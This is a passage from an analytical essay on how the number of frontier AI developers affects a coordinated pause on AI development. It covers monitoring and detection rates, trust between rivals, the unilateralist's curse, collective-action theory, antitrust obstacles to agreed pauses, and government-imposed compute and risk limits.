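| Average time to detect it | 1.2 months | 1.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Monthly chance of detecting a small breach (1 standard deviation) | 17% | 9% | 3.5% |
| Average time to detect it | 6 months | 11 months | 28 months |

For a large breach that continues from month to month, the fall from 85% to 58% delays detection by only about two weeks on average. The number of developers matters much more for a small breach, which would go unnoticed for over two years among twenty developers. The harm from that delay depends on how much progress a developer could make with so little unexplained computing.

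Even with the 5% limit, a group of any size has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

An inspector can make up for a stricter threshold by averaging more independent readings, which reduces random variation and makes a real breach easier to detect. To detect a large breach 85% of the time, the inspector would need 26% more readings per developer in a group of five than in a group of two, and 64% more in a group of twenty. If every reading costs the same and monitoring each developer in a group of two costs 1 unit, the total cost is 2 units for two developers, 6.3 for five and 33 for twenty. At constant accuracy, a central inspector's costs therefore rise somewhat faster than the number of developers, but far more slowly than the costs of mutual checking.

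### How "Test-then-Punish" handles larger groups

*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies how players can sustain cooperation when they can't be sure whether someone has cheated. Each player agrees to choose among several actions with certain probabilities. The others see the actions but not the probabilities, so they need a long record to judge whether a player is keeping to the agreement. Once any player fails a test, everyone stops cooperating permanently.

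One false alarm is enough to end cooperation, so Capitaine and colleagues limit the chance of ever wrongly accusing a given player to γ/N, where N is the number of players and γ is the chance of a false accusation that the whole group will accept. The limit gets stricter as the number of players grows. With γ at 5%, it is 2.5% for two players, 1% for five and 0.25% for twenty. These figures match the limits in the table above, but they apply to the whole life of the agreement instead of one month.

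Their test gives each player a score that starts at 1. After each action, the score is multiplied by the action's probability as estimated from the player's past behaviour, divided by its probability under the agreement. With N players, the score of a player who keeps the agreement has at most a γ/N chance of ever reaching N/γ. A player is judged to have broken the agreement when their score reaches that threshold, which for γ = 0.05 is 40 with two players, 100 with five and 400 with twenty.

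If a breach doubled the score every month, an inspector using this test would detect it after about 5.3 months with two developers, 6.6 with five and 8.6 with twenty. Going from two developers to twenty would add just over three months, because the score grows exponentially. But slower detection means developers have to value the future more for the hold to last, as in the cartel condition.

The score works best against a player who cheats in the same way from the start. Because it covers the player's whole record, a long period of good behaviour can delay detection, which would help a developer that kept a hold for two years and then broke it.

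Capitaine and colleagues offer a second test for changing behaviour, which divides time into blocks and is applied to each one separately. It works against any pattern of cheating, but it no longer limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the agreement. In a hold that lasted for years, false alarms would build up as they do with monthly checks.

Capitaine and colleagues also suggest controlling the false discovery rate, which is the average share of accusations that are wrong. This allows accusations on weaker evidence when several players are cheating at once. But if nobody is cheating, every accusation is wrong, and keeping the false discovery rate below 5% is the same as keeping the chance of any accusation below 5%. The method would therefore offer little benefit for a hold that nearly all developers keep.

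### Checking again before accusing anyone

In *Test-then-Punish*, one failed test ends cooperation. An inspector could instead treat a failed test as a reason to investigate. The first test can then have a higher rate of false alarms, because a false alarm leads only to an investigation.

Suppose the monthly test flags 5% of compliant developers and 91% of those committing a large breach, and a second check then confirms 2% of the false flags and 95% of the correct ones. Together, the two stages catch about 87% of large breaches, whatever the number of developers. Each compliant developer has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each month, so the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 2% for two developers, 6% for five and 21% for twenty. For twenty developers, the two stages catch more large breaches and are less likely to produce a false alarm than the single strict test, which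 caught 58% of large breaches and had a 46% chance of a false alarm within a year.

In a group of twenty developers, the inspector would have to investigate about 12 innocent ones a year, compared with about one in a group of two. If each investigation took as much work as METR's study of Anthropic, the 12 investigations would occupy about six full-time staff.

The improvement depends on the second check using different evidence. If strange power readings raised a false suspicion, checking the same readings again could repeat the mistake, while interviews and tests of internal models might not. Baker and colleagues similarly recommend combining their six methods, because the methods are largely independent and each can cover for weaknesses in the others.

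Second checks also take time, and larger groups can tolerate less delay. An eleven-week investigation would use up the entire lag that twenty developers can tolerate in the standard cartel case. The inspector could reduce this risk by requiring the developer to suspend the suspicious training run until the investigation ended. That would keep a guilty developer from gaining ground, though an innocent one would lose a few weeks of work.

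## How the least cautious developer limits trust

Monitoring can expose a breach, but it can't make an unwilling developer stop. If nineteen of twenty developers stop and one carries on, the most advanced AI keeps getting more dangerous. The nineteen also lose customers to that developer, so they have less reason to keep waiting.

Some developers might continue whatever the others did, because their leaders want to win whatever the consequences or their government orders them to continue. Others might be willing to stop for the common good but believe that the next model is safe. Outsiders often can't tell these two kinds of developer apart. In September, Nvidia's chief executive argued against slowing AI development, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Nvidia profits from the race by selling chips, but its chief executive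 may also believe that the danger is small.

Small doubts about each developer add up. If each of n developers independently has a 5% chance of being unwilling to hold, the chance that at least one is unwilling is 1 − 0.95^n.

| Chance that each developer is unwilling | Two developers | Five developers | Twenty developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 18% |
| 5% | 10% | 23% | 64% |
| 10% | 19% | 41% | 88% |

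For a 90% chance that every developer is willing, each one's chance of being unwilling can be no more than about 5% in a group of two, 2% in a group of five and 0.5% in a group of twenty. Leaders and governments also change. If each developer had a 5% chance every year of becoming unwilling, the chance that at least one did so within three years would be 26% in a group of two, 54% in a group of five and 95% in a group of twenty.

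### How much trust it takes to stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh also study two firms, each unsure whether the other would ever stop. Each firm is either a rational type, which prefers to stop if its rival does too, or a type that never stops. Trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational. As before, stopping is permanent and news of it arrives late.

If news takes two years to arrive on average, the formulas for their numerical example give the following values to a firm, measured in years of current profit:

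| What happens | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both firms race forever | 1.2 |
| The firm stops and its rival never does | 0.7 |
| The firm stops first and a rational rival follows when it finds out | 3.2 |
| Both firms stop at once | 10 |

Compared with racing, a firm that stops first gains about 2.1 if its rival is rational and loses about 0.4 if it isn't. Stopping first is therefore worthwhile if the firm's trust, meaning the probability it assigns to its rival being rational, is above 17%.

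Stopping together on an agreed date takes less trust. Each firm is tempted to keep racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped. Against a rational rival, waiting for proof is worth only 5.5 instead of 10, so a firm prefers to stop on the agreed date if trust is at least 9%.

Below 9% trust, both firms race forever in every equilibrium, even if both are rational. Between 9% and 17%, they may stop together or race forever. Above 17%, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would do better to stop first. Two rational firms could still both fail to stop by bad luck, but the chance of this falls quickly as trust rises, to at most 4% at 50% trust.

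Low trust is more damaging than slow news, which by itself never rules out stopping together.

The trust required in this example is low because racing would probably cause a disaster within about a year, so a firm would lose little by stopping. The required trust would be even lower if developers could leave the hold, because a developer that stopped alone could start again.

### Why faster detection can hurt

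In the cartel condition, faster detection always makes a hold easier to keep. When firms doubt each other, it can have the opposite effect.

| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | Both firms always race if trust is below | Racing forever is not an equilibrium if trust is above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 7% | 30% |
| 2 years | 9% | 17% |
| 1 year | 11% | 11% |
| 6 months | 8% | 8% |
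| No delay | 5% | 5% |

Suppose trust is 10%. With a delay of two years, the firms can stop together on an agreed date. If better monitoring cuts the delay to one year, each firm loses so little by waiting for proof that neither will stop on the agreed date, but news still arrives too slowly for either to stop first, so both race. With a delay of six months, a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow soon enough, so stopping becomes possible again. At this level of trust, the harmful delays are those between about 10 and 18 months.

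Monitoring and trust can't fully replace each other. Even if news arrives instantly, the firms need 5% trust. If news takes more than 15 years, no amount of trust makes stopping first worthwhile.

Fudenberg and Koh analyse trust only between two firms. A rough way to extend their result is to treat all of a developer's rivals as one rival that stops only if every one of them does. With a delay of one year, a developer needs 11% confidence that all its rivals will stop, which means 11% trust in a single rival, 58% in each of four or 89% in each of nineteen. If racing were 40% less dangerous, these figures would be 25%, 71% and 93%. A group of twenty therefore needs much more trust in each member than a pair does, but most of the increase comes as the group grows from two developers to five.

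### Developers that misjudge the danger

A developer with good intentions can also defeat a hold. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider groups in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. In one example, each of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks it would do more good than harm and goes ahead.

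Bostrom and colleagues describe the unilateralist's curse with a model in which each member of a group estimates an action's value to everyone and acts if the estimate is positive. Each estimate equals the true value plus a random error. Even though the members are unbiased on average, the action happens whenever the most optimistic member's estimate is positive. If the action is harmful and each member has a probability p of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one of N members acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

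The table applies their formula to breaking a hold. It gives the harm in standard deviations of the developers' errors, so a harm of 1 is as large as a typical error.

| True harm from breaking the hold | Two developers | Five developers | Twenty developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 58% | 97% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 11% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |

The number of developers matters most when the harm is small compared with their disagreement about it. Better evidence can make up for a larger group. For example, suppose the harm is equal to the developers' typical error in estimating it. If research halved that error, the chance that at least one of twenty developers would breach the hold would fall from 97% to 37%.

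The curse also applies when one member can block something that requires everyone's consent, as each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can with a veto. A single developer could likewise block a hold that begins only when every developer has signed.

Sometimes the breach comes from someone the others hadn't counted. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced it together and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

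### How a group can allow for its most optimistic member

One of three remedies Bostrom and colleagues suggest is for members of the group to share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. This reduces errors, but well-informed people may still disagree, and the information may itself be dangerous. Developers under a hold might not want to show each other the research that convinced them a stronger model was safe.

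A developer that wants to go ahead should also correct its own estimate by asking what it would believe if every other developer had considered the question and decided against. In the paper's example, where true values vary as much as the errors in the estimates, a member should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 in a group of two, about 1.1 in a group of five, and about 1.8 in a group of twenty. Few organisations could make this calculation for a real decision, but larger groups clearly call for more caution.

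The third remedy is for developers to decide as a group, for example by majority vote, and to accept the result even when they disagree with it. If the harm is 1 and the errors are independent, the chance of a majority wrongly voting to break the hold is 2.5% with two developers, 3% with five and less than 0.01% with twenty. Voting therefore makes a large group an advantage instead of a weakness, because the errors tend to cancel out. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA (combining genes from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference in February 1975 produced guidelines.

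A vote raises the question of who should take part. A vote limited to developers able to break the hold would favour optimists, since a developer may lack that ability precisely because it thought building a dangerous model was a bad idea. A developer that intended to go ahead whatever the result would also influence the others without giving anything up.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that many people who defied their peers did good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them probably thought leaking them was wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against a general rule of conformity. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. The historical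 argument is weaker for a hold than for whistleblowing, because societies could usually survive a dissenter's mistake. But a majority can also be too cautious, and keeping a hold long after the danger had passed would delay real benefits.

### Whether developers decide independently

The 64% chance that at least one of twenty developers is unwilling assumes that each developer's willingness is unrelated to the others'. In practice, developers have a lot in common, and staff move between them. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who accused OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, had worked for both, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). An investor with shares in several developers gains less when one overtakes another. Companies in the same country answer to the same government, and most developers learn about the dangers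 from the same tests and accidents.

Suppose each developer still has a 5% chance of being unwilling, but there is a 50% chance that a common influence determines all their decisions at once. Otherwise, each decides independently.

| | Two developers | Five developers | Twenty developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one unwilling, if independent | 10% | 23% | 64% |
| At least one unwilling, with the common influence | 7% | 14% | 35% |
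| All unwilling, if independent | 0.25% | 0.00003% | practically 0% |
| All unwilling, with the common influence | 2.6% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The common influence nearly halves the chance that someone in a group of twenty is unwilling. But it also creates a 2.5% chance that all twenty are unwilling, which would leave nobody to put pressure on them.

Several developers could fail in the same way at once. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that the White House doesn't want the United States to lose its lead over China. If it decided that a hold was helping China, it could press every American developer to speed up. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, so investors might push both for faster growth. If every developer used the same safety test and it was wrong, most of them might vote to go ahead, because a vote cancels out errors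 only when they are at least partly independent.

Developers in different countries have less in common. If two governments fully controlled the choices of twenty companies, and each government had a 5% chance of being unwilling, the chance that at least one would be unwilling is about 10%, the same as for two independent companies.

### Which unwilling developers could break the hold

An unwilling developer can defeat a hold only if it can pass the held level before the hold ends. Suppose five of the twenty developers could certainly do so, and each of the other fifteen has a one-in-five chance of being able to. If each developer has a 5% chance of being unwilling, each of those fifteen has only a 1% chance of being both unwilling and able. The chance that at least one of the twenty is both is then 33%, compared with 64% if all twenty were able.

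This may be too optimistic, because followers have more to gain by continuing while the leaders wait. But it shows that keeping followers from reaching the frontier, for instance by restricting their access to chips, can increase trust as much as persuading them to hold. Such restrictions would not help if a leader were unwilling to hold.

### What evidence could raise trust

Evidence raises trust only if a developer willing to hold is more likely to produce it than an unwilling one. Public support for pacing is easy to offer, and a developer that planned to race might offer it in the hope that others would slow down. Giving outside evaluators lasting access is riskier for such a developer because they might discover its plans.

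Suppose each developer starts with an 80% chance of being willing. Suppose also that willing developers publicly support pacing 90% of the time and unwilling ones 60%, and that willing developers let in evaluators 80% of the time and unwilling ones 10%. The table shows how each kind of evidence, taken separately, changes the 80% under these invented numbers.

| Evidence from every developer | Trust in each | All willing: two | All willing: five | All willing: twenty |
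|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 64% | 33% | 1% |
| Public support | 86% | 73% | 46% | 5% |
| Access for evaluators | 97% | 94% | 86% | 54% |

Public support makes some difference among two developers but almost none among twenty, where only strong evidence about every member is enough.

Developers' own publications are also weak evidence. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, notes Amodei's admission that Anthropic chooses what to include in its reports and what to leave out, even though they run to hundreds of pages. Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators is stronger evidence, and ABC News reported that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI also said it would put off its share sale this year while it worked on safety. The delay is better evidence than a statement if it hurts the company, although a company can have other reasons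 to postpone a sale.

The signatories of the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* are reluctant to slow down alone, like Fudenberg and Koh's rational firms. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that signing helps to establish "common knowledge" that developers may need to coordinate, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Such knowledge could help developers settle on a date to stop together, but signing doesn't bind the signatories' companies to anything.

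Support also tends to come from developers that others already trust. The 20 most prominent signatories work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence, or for organisations connected with them. None works for xAI or a Chinese developer. If four developers are each 99% likely to be willing to hold and a fifth is only 60% likely, the chance that all five are willing is 58%. Raising the four to 99.9% would increase that chance to just 60%, while raising the fifth to 80% would increase it to 77%.

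## Agreements between rivals compared with rules imposed by governments

A developer can refuse to join a voluntary agreement but can't opt out of a law. How much the number of developers matters therefore depends on who enforces the hold.

The terms of a voluntary agreement must suit every developer that could break it. Suppose the longest hold each developer would accept is equally likely to be any length from zero to 24 months. The most reluctant developer determines how long the hold can last. On average, the hold would last at most eight months with two developers, four with five and just over one with twenty. A government could impose a 12-month hold regardless of the number of developers.

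Even developers that want a hold have a reason to let others slow down instead. A developer that slows down may lose customers, while the lower risk benefits all developers and the public, including those that carried on as before.

### Olson's argument about group size

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a member of a group will pay for something that benefits the whole group if its own share of the benefit is larger than the full cost. Suppose that delaying a risky training run costs a developer 10 and benefits the developers by 100 in total. With equal shares, each developer gains 50 in a group of two, 20 in a group of five and 5 in a group of twenty. If nobody else contributed, a developer would still delay the run in a group of two or five, but not in a group of twenty.

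If the cost were 30, no developer in the group of five would act alone either. But each would notice if another stopped contributing, so Olson thought such groups might still reach an agreement. In a large group, one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference, so Olson expected large groups to fail unless someone could force members to contribute or reward only those who did. For a hold, the reward could be access to new chips.

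Unequal benefits can help a large group secure a delay. If one of the twenty developers received 30% of a total benefit of 100, it would gain 30 from a delay that cost it 10, so it would act alone and the others would benefit without contributing. Anthropic's decision to delay its next model fits this pattern, though the company may have had other reasons.

Olson's argument applies best when members divide a fixed benefit. Greater safety isn't always divided this way, because one person's survival doesn't use up anyone else's. The political scientist John Chamberlin showed in 1974 that when every member can enjoy a benefit in full, a larger group may provide more of it in total, even though each member contributes less. Whether Olson's argument applies to a hold therefore depends on what developers want to protect. A company's share of future profits shrinks as rivals join, but its staff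 have just as much reason to avoid a deadly disaster whether the group has two members or twenty.

### Barrett's model of treaties that enforce themselves

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett asked how many countries would stay in a treaty that nobody could force them to keep. He defined a treaty as self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

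A simple version of the model also applies to developers. Each unit of restraint by any developer is worth 1 to every developer, and a developer that exercises q units loses q²/2 by doing so. A developer acting alone chooses one unit, because any further restraint would lose it more than it gained. Members of an agreement also count the benefit to each other, so each member of a k-member agreement chooses k units.

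If k of n developers join an agreement, each member's payoff is n − k + k²/2. A member that leaves cuts its restraint to one unit, and the remaining members cut theirs to k − 1 units each. The payoff of the member that left is then n + k² − 3k + 3/2. Staying is at least as good as leaving only if k² − 4k + 3 is zero or less, so the agreement can have no more than three members. This limit doesn't depend on the total number of developers, because n cancels out. In a group of twenty, a member of a four-member agreement gets 24 if it stays and 25.5 if it leaves.

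| | Two developers | Five developers | Twenty developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the largest stable agreement | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Total restraint without an agreement | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Total restraint with the stable agreement | 4 | 11 | 26 |
| Total restraint if everyone cooperated | 4 | 25 | 400 |
| Share of the possible gain achieved | 100% | 45% | 3% |

These results closely match the popular claim about two, five and twenty developers, but they depend on how members respond when someone leaves. Leaving an agreement of all twenty developers would raise a developer's payoff from 200 to 361.5. The other nineteen could threaten to abandon the agreement, which would leave everyone with 19.5. That threat isn't credible, because they would get 181.5 each by continuing without the developer that left.

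The threat may be easier to believe under a hold. If one developer's breach made everyone else's restraint pointless, the others would have no reason to continue. Knowing this, each developer would want to stay as long as all the others did. Barrett's later book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) draws a similar distinction, using smallpox as an example of a problem that could be solved only if every infected country acted. The small coalitions in the table are therefore a better guide to a slowdown, where each developer's restraint helps a little, than to a hold that a single breach would defeat.

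Barrett found that, depending on the costs and benefits, a treaty with many members can be stable, but only when full cooperation would achieve little more than countries would achieve on their own. Penalties from outside the treaty, such as refusing to sell chips to non-members, could also make a larger agreement stable.

### What a small group saves

Making and enforcing an agreement takes work even when there are only a few developers, according to Kapelko (2026) in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*. In a small group, developers can easily identify partners and notice violations. They can also expect to deal with each other again, so the threat of exclusion from future deals carries weight. But they still have to draw up each deal and check that the other side keeps to it.

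Kapelko studies deals in which two developers share computing power, data or research. The developers have to find out which of their assets fit together, agree how to divide the gains, write a contract without revealing secrets beforehand, and arrange to check on each other. Kapelko assumes, without measuring them, that the costs of doing this are high enough to make direct deals unprofitable, so the model can't be used to work out how many developers would be too many.

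The paper proposes a neutral matchmaker that arranges the deals for a fee and spends the money on alignment research. The fee is "Pigouvian", meaning it equals the harm a deal does to others by speeding up the race. Two developers that met through the matchmaker could avoid the fee by dealing directly next time, but the matchmaker would exclude them if it found out.

Suppose each deal is worth 20 to a developer and its half of the fee is 5. A developer that avoids the fee once saves 5 but risks losing future deals worth 15 each after the fee. If there is one deal per period and the discount factor is 0.9, those future deals are worth 135 today. In a large, changing group, where developers might seldom meet again, future deals could count for much less. With an effective discount factor of 0.2, they would be worth 3.75, which is less than the 5 saved by avoiding the fee.

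Kapelko's argument only partly supports the case for small groups. It suggests that exclusion is a stronger threat in a small group, but that even two developers may fail to agree if a deal is too hard to draft and check. The proposed deals also carry a risk because they speed up development. If too much of the research the fee pays for also improves capabilities, more deals can't make the race safe.

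### Whether a handful of leaders could simply agree

Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks what makes coordination so difficult. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei have all said that AI poses a huge risk, and Grace suggests that people with their power should find the problem fairly tractable. Having only four decision-makers should also make coordination easier, if their number is the main obstacle.

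On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for companies to cooperate on slowing down. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all publicly agreed the same day. According to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

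Grace was therefore right that a few leaders could quickly agree in principle. Turning that agreement into a hold has been much harder. In early December, OpenAI and Anthropic were still debating how to measure capability, and neither had proposed a first limit. The four leaders also couldn't commit Meta or any Chinese company to one. Their own companies depend on investors, who might replace a chief executive or withhold money if growth stopped.

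Most of these obstacles would remain with only two developers. They would still need a measure that both accepted and a way to check each other. They would also face the same legal problem as four developers, because an agreement between two competitors can break antitrust law.

### Why antitrust law discourages an agreed pause

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements by weighing their benefits to competition against the harm, a test called the rule of reason. But they treat some, including agreements to limit output, as illegal whatever the justification.

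Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could treat a pause as illegal per se, because the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. Even under the rule of reason, where a court weighs an agreement's effects on competition, a safety defence might fail. The Supreme Court rejected a safety argument from an engineers' association, which had claimed that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of engineering, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

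A court might be more lenient toward a capability hold agreed between AI companies than toward other agreements between rivals, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in the companies' business. But a company's lawyers have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss. Even if the federal government chose not to sue, states and private customers could.

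On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the part of SpaceX that makes Grok. They claim that an agreed slowdown reduces the value of what they pay for. Huamani reported that they don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation.

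The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. According to Stan, the plaintiffs cite Amodei's remark that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's reply that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption as evidence of intent. No court has yet ruled on these claims, but the suit shows that developers take a legal risk even by answering each other's proposals in public.

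Felstead finds that the legal risk of a pause depends on how developers organise it. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 proposal by Alaga and Schuett, describes four versions of a scheme in which all developers would stop work on similar models whenever one model failed a test for dangerous capabilities. The table gives Felstead's view of the legal risk of each version, and the last column shows how a larger group of developers would affect each one.

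| Version | Who enforces it | Antitrust risk | What each extra developer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Nobody | Low | Another developer that may carry on |
| Developers sign a joint contract | The developers themselves, through contractual penalties | High | Another party that must accept the terms |
| Each developer signs a contract with the same auditor | The auditor | Lower, but still present | Another contract, and more models that could trigger a pause |
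| The law requires tests and pauses | A regulator | Very low | Another company to supervise |

Pauses that carry less legal risk are often harder to enforce. A developer that pauses alone is fairly safe from antitrust law, but its rivals can continue. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause received tens of thousands of signatures, but no developer paused. Commitments, inspections and penalties would make a pause more reliable, but they would also help plaintiffs prove that the developers had an agreement.

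Alaga and Schuett think a shared auditor is especially promising. Developers would sign one contract each with the auditor, so twenty developers would need only twenty contracts, and they wouldn't have to negotiate with each other. But Felstead points out that a failed test at one company would still stop work at its rivals, which resembles an agreement to restrict output.

The auditor version also becomes more disruptive as the group grows. Suppose each developer has a 10% chance per year of failing a test, and each failure stops everyone for three months. Developers would lose an average of about two and a half weeks a year in a group of two, six weeks in a group of five and up to six months in a group of twenty. Alaga and Schuett warn that if developers used different auditors, a company that was behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up.

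Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the companies want protection from competition. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, had already said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

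Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, and one noted that industries have often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. The most common view was that existing law could handle genuine safety cooperation but that guidance would help. The Justice Department can give such guidance in a business review letter, in which it tells companies whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement. A letter might make a narrow agreement less risky, but customers could still sue.

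### What changes when one government enforces the hold

A law requiring developers to stop would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies aren't conspiring when they obey a legal order. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

In a voluntary hold among twenty developers, each must trust the other nineteen to keep their word. Under a law, each needs to believe only that the government will catch and stop any developer that breaks the rules. The law also binds developers that think the danger is exaggerated. Each new company then mainly adds supervision work, which grows much more slowly for a central inspector than for developers checking each other.

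The number of developers still affects how well penalties deter breaches. Suppose the total profit at stake is 100, and a developer that breaks the hold undetected takes all of it. The government catches 80% of breaches in time and withdraws the offender's licence, leaving it with nothing. Breaking the hold is then worth 20 on average. Keeping the hold is worth 50 to each developer if two share the profit equally, 20 if five do and 5 if twenty do.

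Losing its licence would therefore be enough to deter a developer in a group of two, just enough in a group of five, and too little in a group of twenty. With twenty developers, the government would have to catch 95% of breaches or add a fine of about 19, nearly four times what a developer would earn by complying. A small company might be unable to pay such a fine, so personal penalties for its executives could work better.

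The AI Futures Project proposes four rules that the US government could impose. The simplest would temporarily stop all improvement of frontier models. Another would make companies spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving their models. A third, proposed as an alternative to those minimums, would let companies use AI in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The fourth and most ambitious rule would limit how much risk each company may create.

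The rule on computing power works about equally well for any number of companies. If twenty companies share the computing power that two used to own, at most 5% of the total still goes to making models more capable. Having more companies also helps with one part of the rule. Companies would have to publish the results of their safety research, so a company that used its safety allowance to improve its models would pay the full cost and share what it learned with every rival. With twenty companies instead of two, it would be sharing with nineteen rivals rather than one.

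### Dividing a limit on risk

A limit on the risk each company creates depends on how many companies there are. The AI Futures Project applies such a limit to the example from which Gan took several starting figures. In that example, three companies racing for 18 months run a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover. The project suggests that the limit could reduce this risk to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. It puts the average risk for each company at roughly 1% a month.

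The figure is correct if the companies' risks are independent and the period still lasts 18 months. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. For a 60% chance of avoiding a takeover, each company's monthly risk must be 1 − 0.6^(1/54), or 0.94%. With n companies, the formula becomes 1 − 0.6^(1/(18n)).

| Number of companies | Monthly limit per company, over 18 months | Monthly limit per company, over 36 months | Total risk over 18 months if each company stays at 1% a month |
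|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41% | 0.71% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.94% | 0.47% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.57% | 0.28% | 60% |
| 20 | 0.14% | 0.07% | 97% |

A slower pace would probably make the period longer than 18 months, so the limit would have to be below 1% even for three companies. These limits are also averages, and the AI Futures Project expects less risk early and more later, and would set the maximum for any one month higher than the average.

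If the government kept the limit at 1% as more companies joined, twenty companies could all comply and still create a total risk of 97%, which is worse than the full-speed race among three. Lowering the limit would solve this, but assessors would then have to tell whether a company's monthly risk was 0.14% or 0.3%, and nobody can yet estimate such risks that precisely. Even METR's estimates of how much Anthropic had sped up, which is easier to measure, varied by more than a factor of two.

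Dividing the risk also gives existing companies a reason to keep others out. When a group grows from three companies to five, each company's limit falls by about 40%, even if the original three have done nothing wrong. The government could avoid some of this conflict by fixing the total risk allowed and letting companies buy and sell shares of it, as some governments do with pollution permits.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that risk comes only from the most advanced company, which would make the division unnecessary. The total would also be lower than in the table if the same hidden flaw were likely to cause a disaster at every company or at none.

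A rule based on risk requires developers to trust the government's judgment. The AI Futures Project warns that a government could use risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, and that the company would struggle to prove bias. A rule on computing power would be harder to abuse because it applies the same percentages to everyone. Under either rule, each company has to trust one government, no matter how many rivals it has.

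### When the parties are governments

No authority can impose a hold on both the United States and China, so a hold covering both again depends on voluntary agreement. The parties are now governments, so one pair of governments can replace the 190 pairs among twenty developers, as long as each government supervises its own companies. Olson thought that large groups could sometimes succeed in a similar way, by organising as a federation of small groups.

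The AI Futures Project expects an international agreement to take longer to set up than a domestic rule, because at least one more party has to agree. But an agreement could provide years or even decades of extra time, compared with about a year if the United States acted alone.

If the decision is left to governments, one government's refusal can also leave many companies free to continue. In September, President Trump rejected calls to regulate AI and claimed that efforts to limit the technology were part of a "conspiracy", Huamani reported. As long as the US government takes that position, no American developer has to stop, however many of the developers' leaders want a hold.

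The Paris Call, a declaration agreed on 9 November at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron, shows that the number of signatories can be a poor guide to an agreement's coverage. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies. Neither source lists the United States, China, Google or Meta as signatories, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

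The signatories include only two of the roughly five developers with enough computing power to train a frontier model. The two governments that could compel most of the others have not signed.

The commitments are also modest. Developers promised to be able to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. They agreed to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and to share information about serious incidents. The declaration sets no capability limit and no penalty for a company that breaks its promises.

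This is consistent with Barrett's finding that an agreement can attract many members if it requires little beyond what they would do anyway. A stricter agreement between only the United States and China would still cover all five of those developers, and every Chinese company trying to catch up with them, if both governments enforced it.

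## What experiments with groups of different sizes show

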